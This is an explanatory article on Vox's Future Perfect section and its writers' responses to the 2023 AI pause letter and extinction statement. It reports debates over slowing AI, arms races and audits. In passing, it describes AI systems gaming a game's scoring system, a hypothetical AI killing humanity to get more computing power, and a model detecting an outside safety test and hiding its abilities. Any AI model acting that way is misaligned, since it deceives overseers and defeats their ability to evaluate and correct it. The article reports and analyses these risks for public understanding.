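# Vox's Future Perfect on the 2023 AI pause letter and the statement on extinction risk

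## Future Perfect and the two documents of 2023

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox. Its editors choose subjects partly by how much they matter for doing good in the world. Its writers have covered the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence since 2018 and explained why they deserve attention. In spring 2023 they had to judge two public appeals that made those dangers front-page news. In late March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter (the pause letter) asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement (the extinction statement) that set the risk of human extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

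### The section and its writers

Vox launched Future Perfect on 15 October 2018 under Dylan Matthews, a senior correspondent, and Elbert Ventura, the senior policy editor. Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018) reported that day that the two had chosen the lens of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The first day's articles included a Bill Gates interview, an analysis of routes out of extreme poverty and a piece on epidemics. Vox's *The 2025 Future Perfect 25* (2025) describes the founding question as what the staff would cover if told only to write about "the most important stuff in the world", especially what other outlets neglect.

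Kelsey Piper, one of the first three writers, said that Future Perfect assumes its readers care about the most important questions in the world, just as a sports desk assumes its readers care about sports. In *Future Perfect: a year of coverage*, a 2019 talk at an effective altruism conference, Piper also recounted an old argument between Matthews and Ezra Klein, a founder of Vox, from their days covering Senate procedure at the Washington Post. Matthews would ask whether any of it was important, and Klein would answer that if importance were the test, "we'd never write about anything but malaria."

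Future Perfect came to cover AI, as it did malaria, through effective altruism. Effective altruists have long funded work on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects, and many of them count advanced AI among the largest such risks. Piper listed existential risks as a regular subject of the section, along with global health and factory farming.

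She also insisted that Future Perfect was "not an EA project", although she, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists. Vox kept the movement's name off the section partly to protect its editorial independence and partly so that readers would not blame the movement for the section's mistakes. Piper said they would cover it in detail if GiveWell, a charity evaluator that the writers often recommend, turned out to be buying yachts with its donors' money. Because the writers were effective altruists, a reader in 2023 could expect them to start from the view that extinction is worth worrying about. That view does not settle whether a six-month pause is a good idea, and effective altruists disagreed about what to do.

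By August 2022 the team had grown to nine, according to the EA Forum's *Future Perfect* entry. The three most relevant here are Piper, Matthews and Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter. Piper had written about AI from the start. Matthews reported from inside the AI company Anthropic for Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023), published that July. Samuel argued for slowing AI down in an article that HOLO's *Safety First! Sigal Samuel Argues for Slowing Down the AI Arms Race* (2023) lists under 20 March, two days before the date on the pause letter.

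### Funders and their stakes in AI

The Rockefeller Foundation funded Future Perfect's launch with $380,000 over 14 months. It gave the section "very little editorial direction", according to *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*, an interview by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group within effective altruism. Later donors included the hedge-fund investor James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators in 2020 and 2021, and McClave's BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023.

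McClave, one of Future Perfect's funders, invested in Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, whose seven founders had all worked at its rival OpenAI. In his article on Anthropic, Matthews disclosed the investment and mentioned that he recognized several of the company's staff from effective altruism conferences. In 2026 Vox was still telling readers that the foundation's major funder had been an early investor in Anthropic, and that the funders had no input into the section's content.

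Future Perfect was also connected to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, whose family foundation awarded it $200,000 in August 2022 for a reporting project planned for 2023. FTX collapsed that November amid allegations of fraud, and its balance sheet turned out to include a $500 million stake in Anthropic. Future Perfect put the project on hold. Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* quotes a Vox spokesperson as saying that the section had spent $14,000 of the grant and would give the rest to a restitution fund if someone set one up.

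Two of the section's funders had money in the same AI company, which raises the question of how much that should count against its coverage. Defector's article is scathing about newsrooms coming to depend on billionaire donors, but it dismisses the idea that Bankman-Fried bought the newsrooms' loyalty. Vox's ethics guidelines promise disclosure when the site covers a company with which it has a current grant or investment relationship. McClave's stake belongs to a donor rather than to Vox, but the section discloses it anyway.

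It is also hard to say which way a stake in Anthropic would push a writer judging the pause letter. A halt at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, would have given companies below that level time to catch up with OpenAI, but would then have stopped them at the same point. Readers should know about the ties, but they can't infer from them how a writer would judge the letter.

### The position Future Perfect brought to 2023

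Piper published "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity" on 21 December 2018, two months after Future Perfect's launch and almost four years before ChatGPT. The EA Handbook (2020), a set of readings for newcomers to effective altruism, opens its chapter on risks from AI with the article.

The worry behind that case concerns alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. In his 2023 article, Matthews attributed the reasoning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their view, a sufficiently advanced AI would be much more intelligent than people, who probably cannot program such a system to act precisely as they wish. Humanity's fate would then depend on whatever the system does pursue, and humanity might not survive. The argument does not depend on the AI being malicious or on the company that built it being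 run by someone with bad intentions.

That last point shaped how Piper thought about publicity. In her 2019 talk she described two stories that newspaper readers might take away. In the simple one, technology companies are about to do something stupid and governments should regulate them first. In the more complicated one, any group that builds advanced AI, whether a company, a government or a nonprofit, will run into very hard technical problems, and the results will probably be bad even under rules that had looked very conservative. She feared that coverage might persuade the public of the simple story when the complicated one was true, and use up public goodwill on measures that missed the problem. She said she was unsure whether the section's AI articles did more good than harm in this respect. Her concern sets a demanding standard for the 2023 documents, because an appeal can be right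 about the danger and still propose something that does not help solve the technical problem.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly asks "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the stage at which a developer fits a model to vast amounts of data, before anyone uses it. The letter calls for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs cannot pause quickly.

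The pause letter's stated reason is an AI race, in which each company or country fears that slowing down would give another the lead. The letter describes the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control. It asks whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, or risk losing control of civilization. Only the last two are existential worries, so someone could sign because of concerns about misinformation and jobs alone.

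The letter proposes that labs and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high standard borrowed from criminal law. The supporting footnote cites a much weaker OECD principle, that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers develop regulation: new authorities for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, auditing and certification, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Research on making existing systems more accurate and trustworthy would continue.

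The exact threshold was less clear, because the letter gives no number for "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), issued on 31 March, proposed the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so that a pause "could, for example" cover runs above some threshold. But OpenAI had withheld details about GPT-4, as Akhil (2023) pointed out the same day in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, so an outsider would have lacked the reference point needed to verify a pause pegged to GPT-4. A workable version needed either a disclosure from OpenAI or a fixed figure chosen by someone else.

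The length of the pause is similarly loose. The letter calls for at least six months, but it also says that powerful systems should be developed only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. It doesn't specify whether the pause ends when the time is up or when that condition is met. In the FAQ, the institute conceded that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and presented the pause as a way to gather political will for them. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but no general pause followed.

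The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the public saw it about a week later. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* reports that the institute released it on a Wednesday, which was 29 March. Somebody had shared the embargoed text on social media, and pranksters added false names before the institute was ready to publish.

That confusion affects the signature counts. At the release, TIME reported more than 1,000 names and could not verify that all of them were genuine. Kahn (2023), writing in Fortune on the morning of 29 March, reported more than 1,100. Two days later the institute's newsletter put the figure above 30,000, and the letter's page has since shown 31,810. If the newsletter was right, nearly everyone who ever signed did so in the first few days. The large totals are uncertain in any case, because the institute vouched in its FAQ only for the names at the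 top of the list.

The pause letter's signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, also signed, as did at least four Google employees, three of them from its AI lab DeepMind. TIME found no OpenAI employees on the list as of 28 March, though the name of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had briefly appeared there.

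Institute staff had written the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories saw it only when asked to sign, and the institute acknowledged that not all of them agreed with every word. Signatories gave different reasons for signing. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, told TIME that he saw serious near-term and long-term risks and that companies had lost interest in responsibility. Simeon Campos, who ran a safety startup, argued that nobody can manage the risks of a system whose inventors don't know what it can do.

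### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's statement was much shorter. Its signatories endorsed only one 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The statement was deliberately short. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence in place of a longer letter. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times the aim was to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. Each extra clause in a joint text can give someone a reason not to sign, and the pause letter had included a threshold, a deadline and a list of reforms.

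The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is also meant, according to its short preamble, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. A belief is common knowledge when people hold it, know that the others hold it, and know that the others know this too. A researcher who worries about extinction but thinks colleagues would find the worry embarrassing may keep quiet, and the colleagues may do the same. A public list of names ends this silence by showing them that others share the worry, even if it changes nobody's mind about AI.

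The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names the heads of three leading AI companies among the signatories, Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did Russell, executives from Microsoft and professors from Chinese universities. More than 350 people had signed by the time of the release. The center confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, a check the pause letter lacked in its first days. Meta's leaders did not sign, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted the absence of Yann LeCun, the Meta scientist who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Critics soon asked what company heads stood to gain by warning about a product they were still building.

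### A request and a ranking

The pause letter is a request for action. It specifies who should stop, what they should stop doing, the minimum length of the pause, and who should step in if they refuse. People can therefore judge it like any policy proposal, by asking whether the labs would comply, what the six months would achieve, and what drawbacks the halt would have.

The extinction statement ranks problems but includes no deadline, responsible body or remedy. Hendrycks mentioned guardrails, institutions and global cooperation in the press release, but the signatories had not endorsed his remarks. The release's headline, which put extinction risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", was also stronger than the sentence they signed, because "alongside" puts AI on the same list as nuclear war without claiming that the two dangers are equally large or likely.

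Signing one document did not commit a person to the other. The text of the pause letter does not contain the word "extinction", and a person worried mainly about propaganda or jobs could support a pause while thinking that talk of extinction was overblown. Someone else could rank extinction among the world's most urgent problems and still expect a six-month pause to accomplish nothing, or even to make things worse. Bengio and Russell signed both. Altman's name appeared on the pause letter and was later removed, but he signed the extinction statement, which contained no specific request of OpenAI.

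## Sigal Samuel's case for slowing down AI

Samuel had argued for slower AI development before either document appeared. Her article *The case for slowing down AI* (2023) ran in The Highlight, Vox's section for long features, in an edition that the Future Perfect team titled "Against doomerism". The team wanted to give readers grounds for hope about the future, and Samuel's article fits that aim better than its subject suggests. She points out that, unlike the nuclear bomb, which can't be uninvented, a catastrophic AI hasn't been built yet, so people can still decide not to build one.

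Listings give different publication dates for the article. Upcarta gives 13 March 2023 and an earlier subtitle, while *Daily-Dose* (2023), an archive of news feeds, has the article in its Vox feed for Monday 20 March, with other pieces from the same edition still to come that week. The later date fits the text better because Samuel mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI announced two weeks before the pause letter, according to *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause* (Kelly, 2023). The 13 March date may belong to an early version. Either way, Samuel wrote before the letter's release and doesn't mention it, though people soon began to introduce her article with news of the letter.

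### Why slower would be safer

Samuel's argument begins with alignment. She imagines someone asking a very capable system to count the atoms in the universe. The system works out that it could do better with all the computing power on Earth, so it releases an engineered virus that kills everyone and leaves the machines running. She admits this sounds far-fetched, but researchers had already documented more than 60 smaller cases of AI systems doing something their designers didn't want, such as getting a high score in a video game by hacking the scoring system.

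She also counts Amazon's hiring algorithm as an alignment failure. It looked for applicants like those the company had preferred in the past and ended up rejecting women. The example gives people who doubt that AI could kill everyone a reason to want development to slow until engineers know more and regulators catch up. Samuel calls extinction speculative, and cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of the machine learning researchers who responded saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. The survey is good evidence that worry was common in the field, though the researchers had no tested method for estimating that chance.

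Ajeya Cotra, who analyzed AI for the foundation Open Philanthropy, told Samuel that she would ideally halt work on more powerful AI for five to ten years. Society would get used to the systems it already had, and experts would study their safety until further study yielded little. Developers would then make AI slightly more powerful and wait another five to ten years.

Cotra thinks people should ask how suddenly AI will transform the economy as well as when. If the transformation takes 20 years, she would rather see capabilities improve gradually throughout than have all work on them stop for 18 years and then surge in the last two. Computing power would keep growing during the long pause, so AI might afterwards advance even faster than it did in 2023. Her own ideal also includes long pauses, but it guards against such a surge by allowing only a small step after each one.

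Samuel compares gradual improvement in AI to the early Covid-19 advice to "flatten the curve". Quarantine spread infections over a longer period so that hospitals had room for patients. She argues that slower AI progress would likewise give society time to adapt. The pace of change matters as well as the arrival date, because the same amount of change can do more damage if it comes all at once. Courts and schools can absorb only so much in a year, and safety researchers need time to study one system before a stronger one replaces it.

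The comparison to an epidemic curve fits less well at the end. An epidemic wave recedes, and someone who falls ill later may find a free hospital bed or a vaccine. AI capabilities accumulate, so even if progress is slower, people eventually have to live with the most powerful system anyone has built. If nobody has solved alignment by then, they face the same danger later.

The two remedies also work differently. Quarantine directly cuts infections by keeping infected people at home, where they meet fewer people. Samuel's equivalent is investment in safety, which she says would slow AI down. That might happen if companies moved researchers away from capabilities work or if regulators required safety tests before release. But a company can pay for safety research with new money and keep building at the same speed, and if that research makes its models more reliable, they are easier to sell.

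### The debt to Katja Grace

Much of Samuel's reasoning comes from Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people who feared extinction would rather try to design a perfectly good superintelligence than stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Samuel's suggestion that "we could just ... not build the doom machine" echoes the essay's subtitle. Samuel also takes her historical precedents and her main arguments about the arms race from the essay, and credits Grace for them.

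Grace was arguing with the AI safety community, where in her experience people dismissed slowing down without much thought. Samuel wrote for the public and called the idea "practically taboo within the tech industry". Samuel also reached a firmer conclusion. She saw "good reason to think" that slowing AI would be a very good idea, whereas Grace could "go either way" on whether any near-term attempt would be. Grace's tentative guess was yes, but her main point was that people should think about it.

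### Whether progress is inevitable

Samuel often heard Silicon Valley technologists say that if they didn't build something, someone else would. She answers with examples from Grace. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. The scientists who first learned to combine DNA from different organisms organized a moratorium on their own work, then adopted guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement to avoid it.

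These cases refute the claim that people build everything they can. They are weaker evidence about AI, because none of them offered both quick profits and military power. A country without a strep vaccine loses lives, but a rival's vaccine doesn't threaten its security. Researchers adopted the DNA moratorium when their field was young and no large industry depended on it. Grace considers human cloning and genetic modification economically valuable, but a country would see little return until the children grew up. Samuel herself cites an estimate that the market for generative AI alone could exceed $100 billion by 2030.

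Grace's full list has closer comparisons. Nuclear energy and fracking had obvious commercial value, and nuclear weapons had military value, though she wonders in passing whether such weapons "just aren't useful". But a technology qualifies for her list if its research or uptake has been drastically slower than it could have been, even if many countries use it. The precedents therefore support slowing a valuable technology much better than they support stopping one.

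Grace also argues that economic forces are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Samuel leaves out this example. It would have helped her case little, because penicillin was delayed by a lack of people pursuing it, whereas Microsoft, Google and Baidu were hurrying to release rival chatbots by March 2023.

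The strep vaccine also shows that restraint can do harm. Grace says that societies commonly slow technologies for the sake of "even probably-excessive caution". In medicine, such caution can lead to deaths. *No to the AI Pause*, a newsletter post from the week of the letter, argues for faster AI progress because generative AI could end a half-century of slow productivity growth and make the United States wealthier and healthier. Its writer had already responded to Samuel's article. Samuel acknowledges possible benefits in drug discovery and climate modeling but says the risks are huge. She doesn't estimate what people would lose from a delay.

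Samuel also recounts a precedent that counts against her case, and it is the one closest to a military race. The physicist Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and asked the British War Office to keep the patent secret. After the discovery of fission in 1938, he persuaded some other scientists to withhold their results so that Nazi Germany couldn't use them. Then he came to fear that Germany would build a bomb anyway, and he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an American program. *No to the AI Pause* treats the episode as a case of scientists calling for acceleration, but it was also a case of restraint, which Szilard gave up when he feared that Germany wouldn't share it.

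Samuel accepts that incentives can make a technology feel "as inevitable as, say, gravity", and spends much of her reply on ways to change them. Several come from a 2022 paper by researchers at Anthropic. Governments could give academics cheap computing power, so that people without a product to sell could act as a counterweight to companies, and they could turn voluntary good practice into binding standards. The public could shame companies for reckless work. Samuel also takes from Grace the idea that journals might verify a result and announce it without releasing details that would help other labs go faster. Binding standards address the incentive problem most directly because they also apply to a company's competitors. Cheap computing for academics could undermine the aim of slowing AI down, since more people would be building advanced systems.

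The taboo Samuel described has since faded. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Altman spoke publicly of the need to pace it. The incentives to race have weakened less. That September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race on their own.

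### The arms race with China

Three days after Microsoft launched its new Bing in February 2023, Samuel asked the company's executives whether the US should slow down AI. One replied that Americans should first ask whether China would slow down, and said he didn't believe for a moment that it would. Critics of the pause letter raised the same objection. The day the letter came out, the Center for Data Innovation, an industry-backed group, warned against "allowing China to gain an advantage" (ITIF, *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is 'Dangerous'*, 2023).

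Part of Samuel's reply is that AI has no single finish line. Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET, a research center on security and technology, told her that AI covers a huge range of technologies with many uses. Toner had compared asking who will get AI first to asking who will get electricity first. This argument is persuasive for ordinary economic competition, where a country gains by using a technology widely and well. It is less persuasive when the concern is extinction, because if one system could become powerful enough to overwhelm humanity, a government could reasonably care a great deal about who builds it first.

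Grace's reply accepts the race and asks whether running it makes sense. She sets up a game in which two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. She then adds a chance that any building at all destroys everything, at a cost of ten units to each player. Her assumptions give one player these expected payoffs:

| Your choice and your rival's | No chance of destruction | 50 percent chance | Certain destruction |
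|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If building AI carries no risk of destruction, each player does best by building it whatever the rival does, which is the classic arms race. If destruction is certain, building is never the better choice. At a 50 percent risk, each player does best by copying the other.

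With these payoffs, building is always the better choice if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent. Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 percent, which would favor racing. But she says she made the payoffs up, and extinction should count as a far greater loss than losing a race. If it counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, a player whose rival holds back should hold back too once the chance passes about 8 percent. A player whose rival builds should still build unless the chance exceeds 90 percent, because in this game the rival has already exposed everyone to the danger and a second builder adds none. The executive was therefore right to ask about China.

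Samuel gives reasons to doubt his answer. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told her that China might develop AI even more slowly than the US, because its government wants technology that is secure and controllable. A chatbot that says unpredictable things about politics could be a serious problem for the Communist Party. Chinese restraint on public chatbots is therefore plausible, but a government can censor chatbots and still build powerful systems for its army or laboratories.

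She also quotes Grace's claim that a country that pursues safety aggressively can "get the other side halfway to full safety", and that this is worth more than the lost chance of winning. In Grace's essay, the claim describes one setting of a more complicated model, in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed. Grace assumed, rather than found, that half of one side's safety work would carry over to the other. She chose the setting to show that going slowly can be best even where racing looks sensible, and warned that such models "probably aren't very good" and that their results change with many plausible inputs. Samuel quotes the claim without those warnings. It still supports the more modest point that a country that publishes useful safety research may benefit even if a rival wins. How much it benefits depends on whether the rival uses the research.

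Grace also argues that if only fear of China keeps the US from regulating AI, China could propose that both slow down, and the US would agree. Grace later returned to the arms race comparison in TIME. Samuel presents such an agreement as possible, though she doesn't call it easy, and compares it with nuclear nonproliferation. For readers who doubt that China would agree, she mentions US export controls on advanced chips, which could slow China without its consent. She concedes that the controls might also make diplomacy harder. A government trying to cut off a rival's chips will have trouble persuading it that a proposal for a joint slowdown is made in good faith.

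### Building AI to learn how to make it safe

Some of the researchers most worried about AI were also building it. They told themselves they had to work with advanced systems to learn how those systems fail. Samuel reports their analogy that people who knew only horses and carts could not have written good safety rules for cars.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, had answered this objection in 2018. She thought people in the age of carts might well have invented seat belts, pedestrian-free roads and an agreement about which side to drive on. Samuel added that by 2023 the world was somewhere between the cart and a Tesla. Cotra said she would have had more sympathy for the objection ten years earlier, before large language models existed. Grace told Samuel that researchers had "heaps" of work to do on what happens inside existing systems.

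This is a good answer to anyone who claims that safety research must wait for stronger AI. But someone can agree that there is plenty to study now and still think that a year of delay would help more later, when researchers could test their ideas on systems closer to the dangerous ones. If political support for a slowdown is limited, using it early could waste it. In her essay, Grace lists this argument with other reasons why speed might help safety, and calls them all plausible "but also plausibly wrong".

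There is also a case for an early delay, because some research can only proceed in order. Scientists have to discard one theory before they can form a better one, and hiring more people later won't make up for the lost years. Neither Samuel nor Grace settles how to weigh this against the value of better test subjects. Samuel's reply shows that researchers could make good use of a slowdown in 2023, but not that 2023 was the best time for one.

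### From slowing down to a six-month pause

Samuel's case covers far more than the six-month halt the pause letter requested. For Grace, slowing down can mean a general fall in funding, a shift of people and money toward less risky work, or a halt on certain systems until developers are confident they are safe. Samuel's own suggestions range from public disapproval to limits on chip exports. A reader could accept everything in Samuel's article and still reject the letter's halt as too short, or prefer permanent safety standards to a temporary stop.

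Cotra wanted AI to advance in small steps, with time to adapt between them. A pause could fail that test if it let developers take a large step once training resumed. The letter proposed safety protocols that are relevant to her concern, but it set no limit on the size of the next step.

According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary that supports the 2026 petition, the petition's organizers later drew this distinction themselves, using the word "pacing" to set their proposal apart from a pause or a shutdown. They asked governments to prepare ways to slow AI, without asking them to use them right away.

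## Kelsey Piper on whether a six-month pause would help

Piper shared Samuel's wish for slower AI development, but she doubted that the pause letter would bring it about. She explained why in *Is it time for a pause?* (2023), an essay for *Planned Obsolescence*, a blog about AI written mainly by her and Ajeya Cotra. The essay did not appear in Vox, so its judgments are Piper's and not Future Perfect's. She wrote it within days of the letter's release, since she says the letter came out "on Wednesday", and the EA Forum reposted it on 6 April.

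### The pause that matters most

Piper thought the most important time to pause would be when the next model would be "powerful enough to obsolete humans entirely". She thought developers should then stop and take as long as they need to work on alignment with the models they already have. People can still find and correct the faults of weaker models, but a misaligned system that powerful might take control and leave nobody able to do so. Her pause would last until the alignment work was done, whereas the letter asked for at least six months.

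Piper didn't know how far off that moment was. Many of the people building powerful AI expected a system that would change the world within three to five years. She thought they were probably wrong, but suspected that such a system would arrive within 15 or 20 years. She was much more hopeful about a good outcome in 20 years than in five. If it were up to her, she wrote, she would slow down "starting now — and then later slow down even more."

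Piper favored starting early because she considered spring 2023 a "golden age for alignment work". After decades of speculation about alignment, researchers finally had models capable enough to experiment on. They could try to change a model's behavior, measure what it could do and look for signs of deception. Piper expected a lot of progress from five years of such work. Like Cotra, she ideally wanted developers to make models slightly bigger, test them, pause and repeat.

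Piper therefore thought the value of a pause in 2023 depended mostly on whether it helped people recognize the brink later and stop there. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that he didn't expect anyone to know with confidence when they were one step away from dangerous AI. If he is right, developers can't rely on a plan to stop at the last moment and would have to stop well before it seemed necessary.

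### Audits instead of a pause

Piper wanted labs to commit to having outsiders audit each new generation of models for dangerous capabilities. She was "much more excited" about audits and oversight before training than about pauses, which she considered hard to enforce.

OpenAI had already tried something similar with GPT-4, letting an outside group, ARC, test whether the model might pose an existential threat. Mowshowitz was glad ARC ran the test but thought it accomplished little in itself. ARC had examined a weaker version than the released one, and less than two weeks after the release OpenAI connected GPT-4 to plug-ins that extended its abilities. He also pointed out that a model dangerous enough to fail such a test might be dangerous during training, or might detect the test and hide its abilities.

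Auditing before training avoids some of this, but auditors can't examine a model that doesn't exist yet, so they have to study its predecessor and estimate how much the next training run will add. Their findings protect people only if someone can stop the run, so Piper's alternative still requires the power to impose a pause. It would, however, give people evidence about when to use that power.

David Karpf, a critic of the industry, made a related point in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed outside monitoring of AI companies that year and compared it to bank supervision. Karpf replied that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

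### What six months could buy

Piper also asked whether the request was too small. She assumed the signatories would agree with her that something more continuous and ambitious than a single pause was needed. She thought a modest first step might help people see the problem and prepare them for larger steps, but it might also mislead them about how much work a solution would take. She didn't know which was more likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another critic of the letter, worried that an early call for a pause would make people less likely to heed later alarms.

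Piper thought that a six-month pause would achieve little by itself, especially if it was voluntary and the least cooperative companies could ignore it. If governments and labs used the time to set binding standards, develop good tests for dangerous models and hold a much larger national conversation, the pause "could change everything". But the labs might go straight back to building powerful models, and people might conclude that the pause had been for show.

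The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked why the institute had chosen six months rather than six weeks or six years. Mowshowitz answered that six weeks was too short to accomplish anything and that nobody would agree to six years. He said six months might be acceptable to the labs and still long enough to keep going afterwards. His answer gives a reason to think people might accept six months, but it doesn't show that anyone could finish a particular piece of safety work in that time.

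A longer pause risks the surge that worried Cotra, a problem known as hardware overhang. Readers of the forum copy of Piper's essay discussed a version of this argument by Matthew Barnett, who opposed the moratorium. He argued that the longer a ban on large training runs lasts, the bigger the leap when it ends. Fear of that leap, in his view, gives people a reason to extend the ban, which makes the leap even bigger. He added that a war could end the ban suddenly.

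Mowshowitz accepted that a long pause could create an overhang but didn't think six months would create much of one. Six months might not have delayed much either. According to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, most people expected AI companies to need more than six months of preparation before training their next big model. In mid-April 2023, Altman confirmed that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. A pause short enough to avoid a dangerous leap could thus end before it delayed any training runs. Piper's ideal of repeated small steps deals with overhang better, if something limits the size of each step.

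### An uneven burden

Most labs couldn't have trained a model larger than GPT-4 within six months. Piper thought OpenAI might be the only company able to obey or defy the request to pause. That made the proposal look like an attempt to hold back a commercial rival, particularly since Musk was reportedly working on a competitor to OpenAI. She didn't think this was Musk's only motive, but she expected regulations to win less support if they looked like attempts to hold back competitors.

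She also feared that an uneven pause would backfire. If other labs caught up while OpenAI waited, OpenAI might try to win back its lead with a larger training run than it had planned. Piper wanted a policy that placed a burden on every company.

Mowshowitz thought this worry was exaggerated. During the pause, OpenAI could keep collecting data and refining its methods, use the spare computing power to improve GPT-4, and then train a better successor six months later. He wasn't sure OpenAI had a lead where it mattered in the long run, and he thought a lead that six months could destroy wasn't worth much. His reply makes the pause look safer for OpenAI but also less useful, because safety researchers gain little time if the company loses so little progress.

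### Practice for a later pause

Mowshowitz still supported the letter. He thought its importance lay "almost entirely" in its symbolic value and the precedents it could set. In his view, the biggest barrier to cooperation is often that nobody believes the others will cooperate. A short pause that barely set the companies back could show them that they could stop together. He thought they should practice before the danger was clear, because once it was clear, it would be too late to learn.

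He also thought that training was the right stage to practice on. A large training run is slow and expensive and requires specialized equipment, so governments and rivals have some hope of noticing it. Once a company has released a model, small groups can build on it in ways that are much harder to control.

But the argument from precedent works only if the companies pause. Mowshowitz himself saw little chance of that, and labs that ignore a public request without consequences may find the next one easier to ignore. One reader of the forum copy of Piper's essay, finnhambly, wasn't convinced that practice was a good enough reason "to pursue a bad policy".

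Mowshowitz also dismissed objections about political feasibility too quickly. He said nobody was suggesting that the government enforce this first step, but the letter, which he reproduces in full, calls on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs can't agree quickly. People who disliked a government ban were therefore objecting to something the institute had proposed.

He objected mainly to the letter's standard for new systems, which required confidence that their effects would be positive. He thought this came close to a ban, because few new technologies with wide social effects could meet it. He would have asked for certainty that people could contain the system and that it posed no existential risk. He thought the institute had deliberately combined that risk with concerns about jobs and propaganda, since a pause in training could give people time to prepare a response to both.

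### Why the early signatories signed

Piper suspected that many signatories shared her doubts. That spring, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of them for a course paper, *Why They're Worried* (2023). They emailed the first hundred signatories who had public email addresses and nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions (about 26 percent). They spoke with 21 signatories, and others answered written questions. The participants included computer scientists, law professors and company executives on five continents.

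Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, didn't believe anyone who signed had expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directed research at an AI institute, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

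Most wanted attention from developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others hoped to hurry governments along or to correct what they saw as the public's misunderstanding of AI. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud and the concentration of power in a few companies. They agreed that AI was developing too fast and that the free market shouldn't have sole control of it, but they disagreed about how strict regulation should be. James Koppel, who worried most about existential risk, thought nobody should build AI with even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

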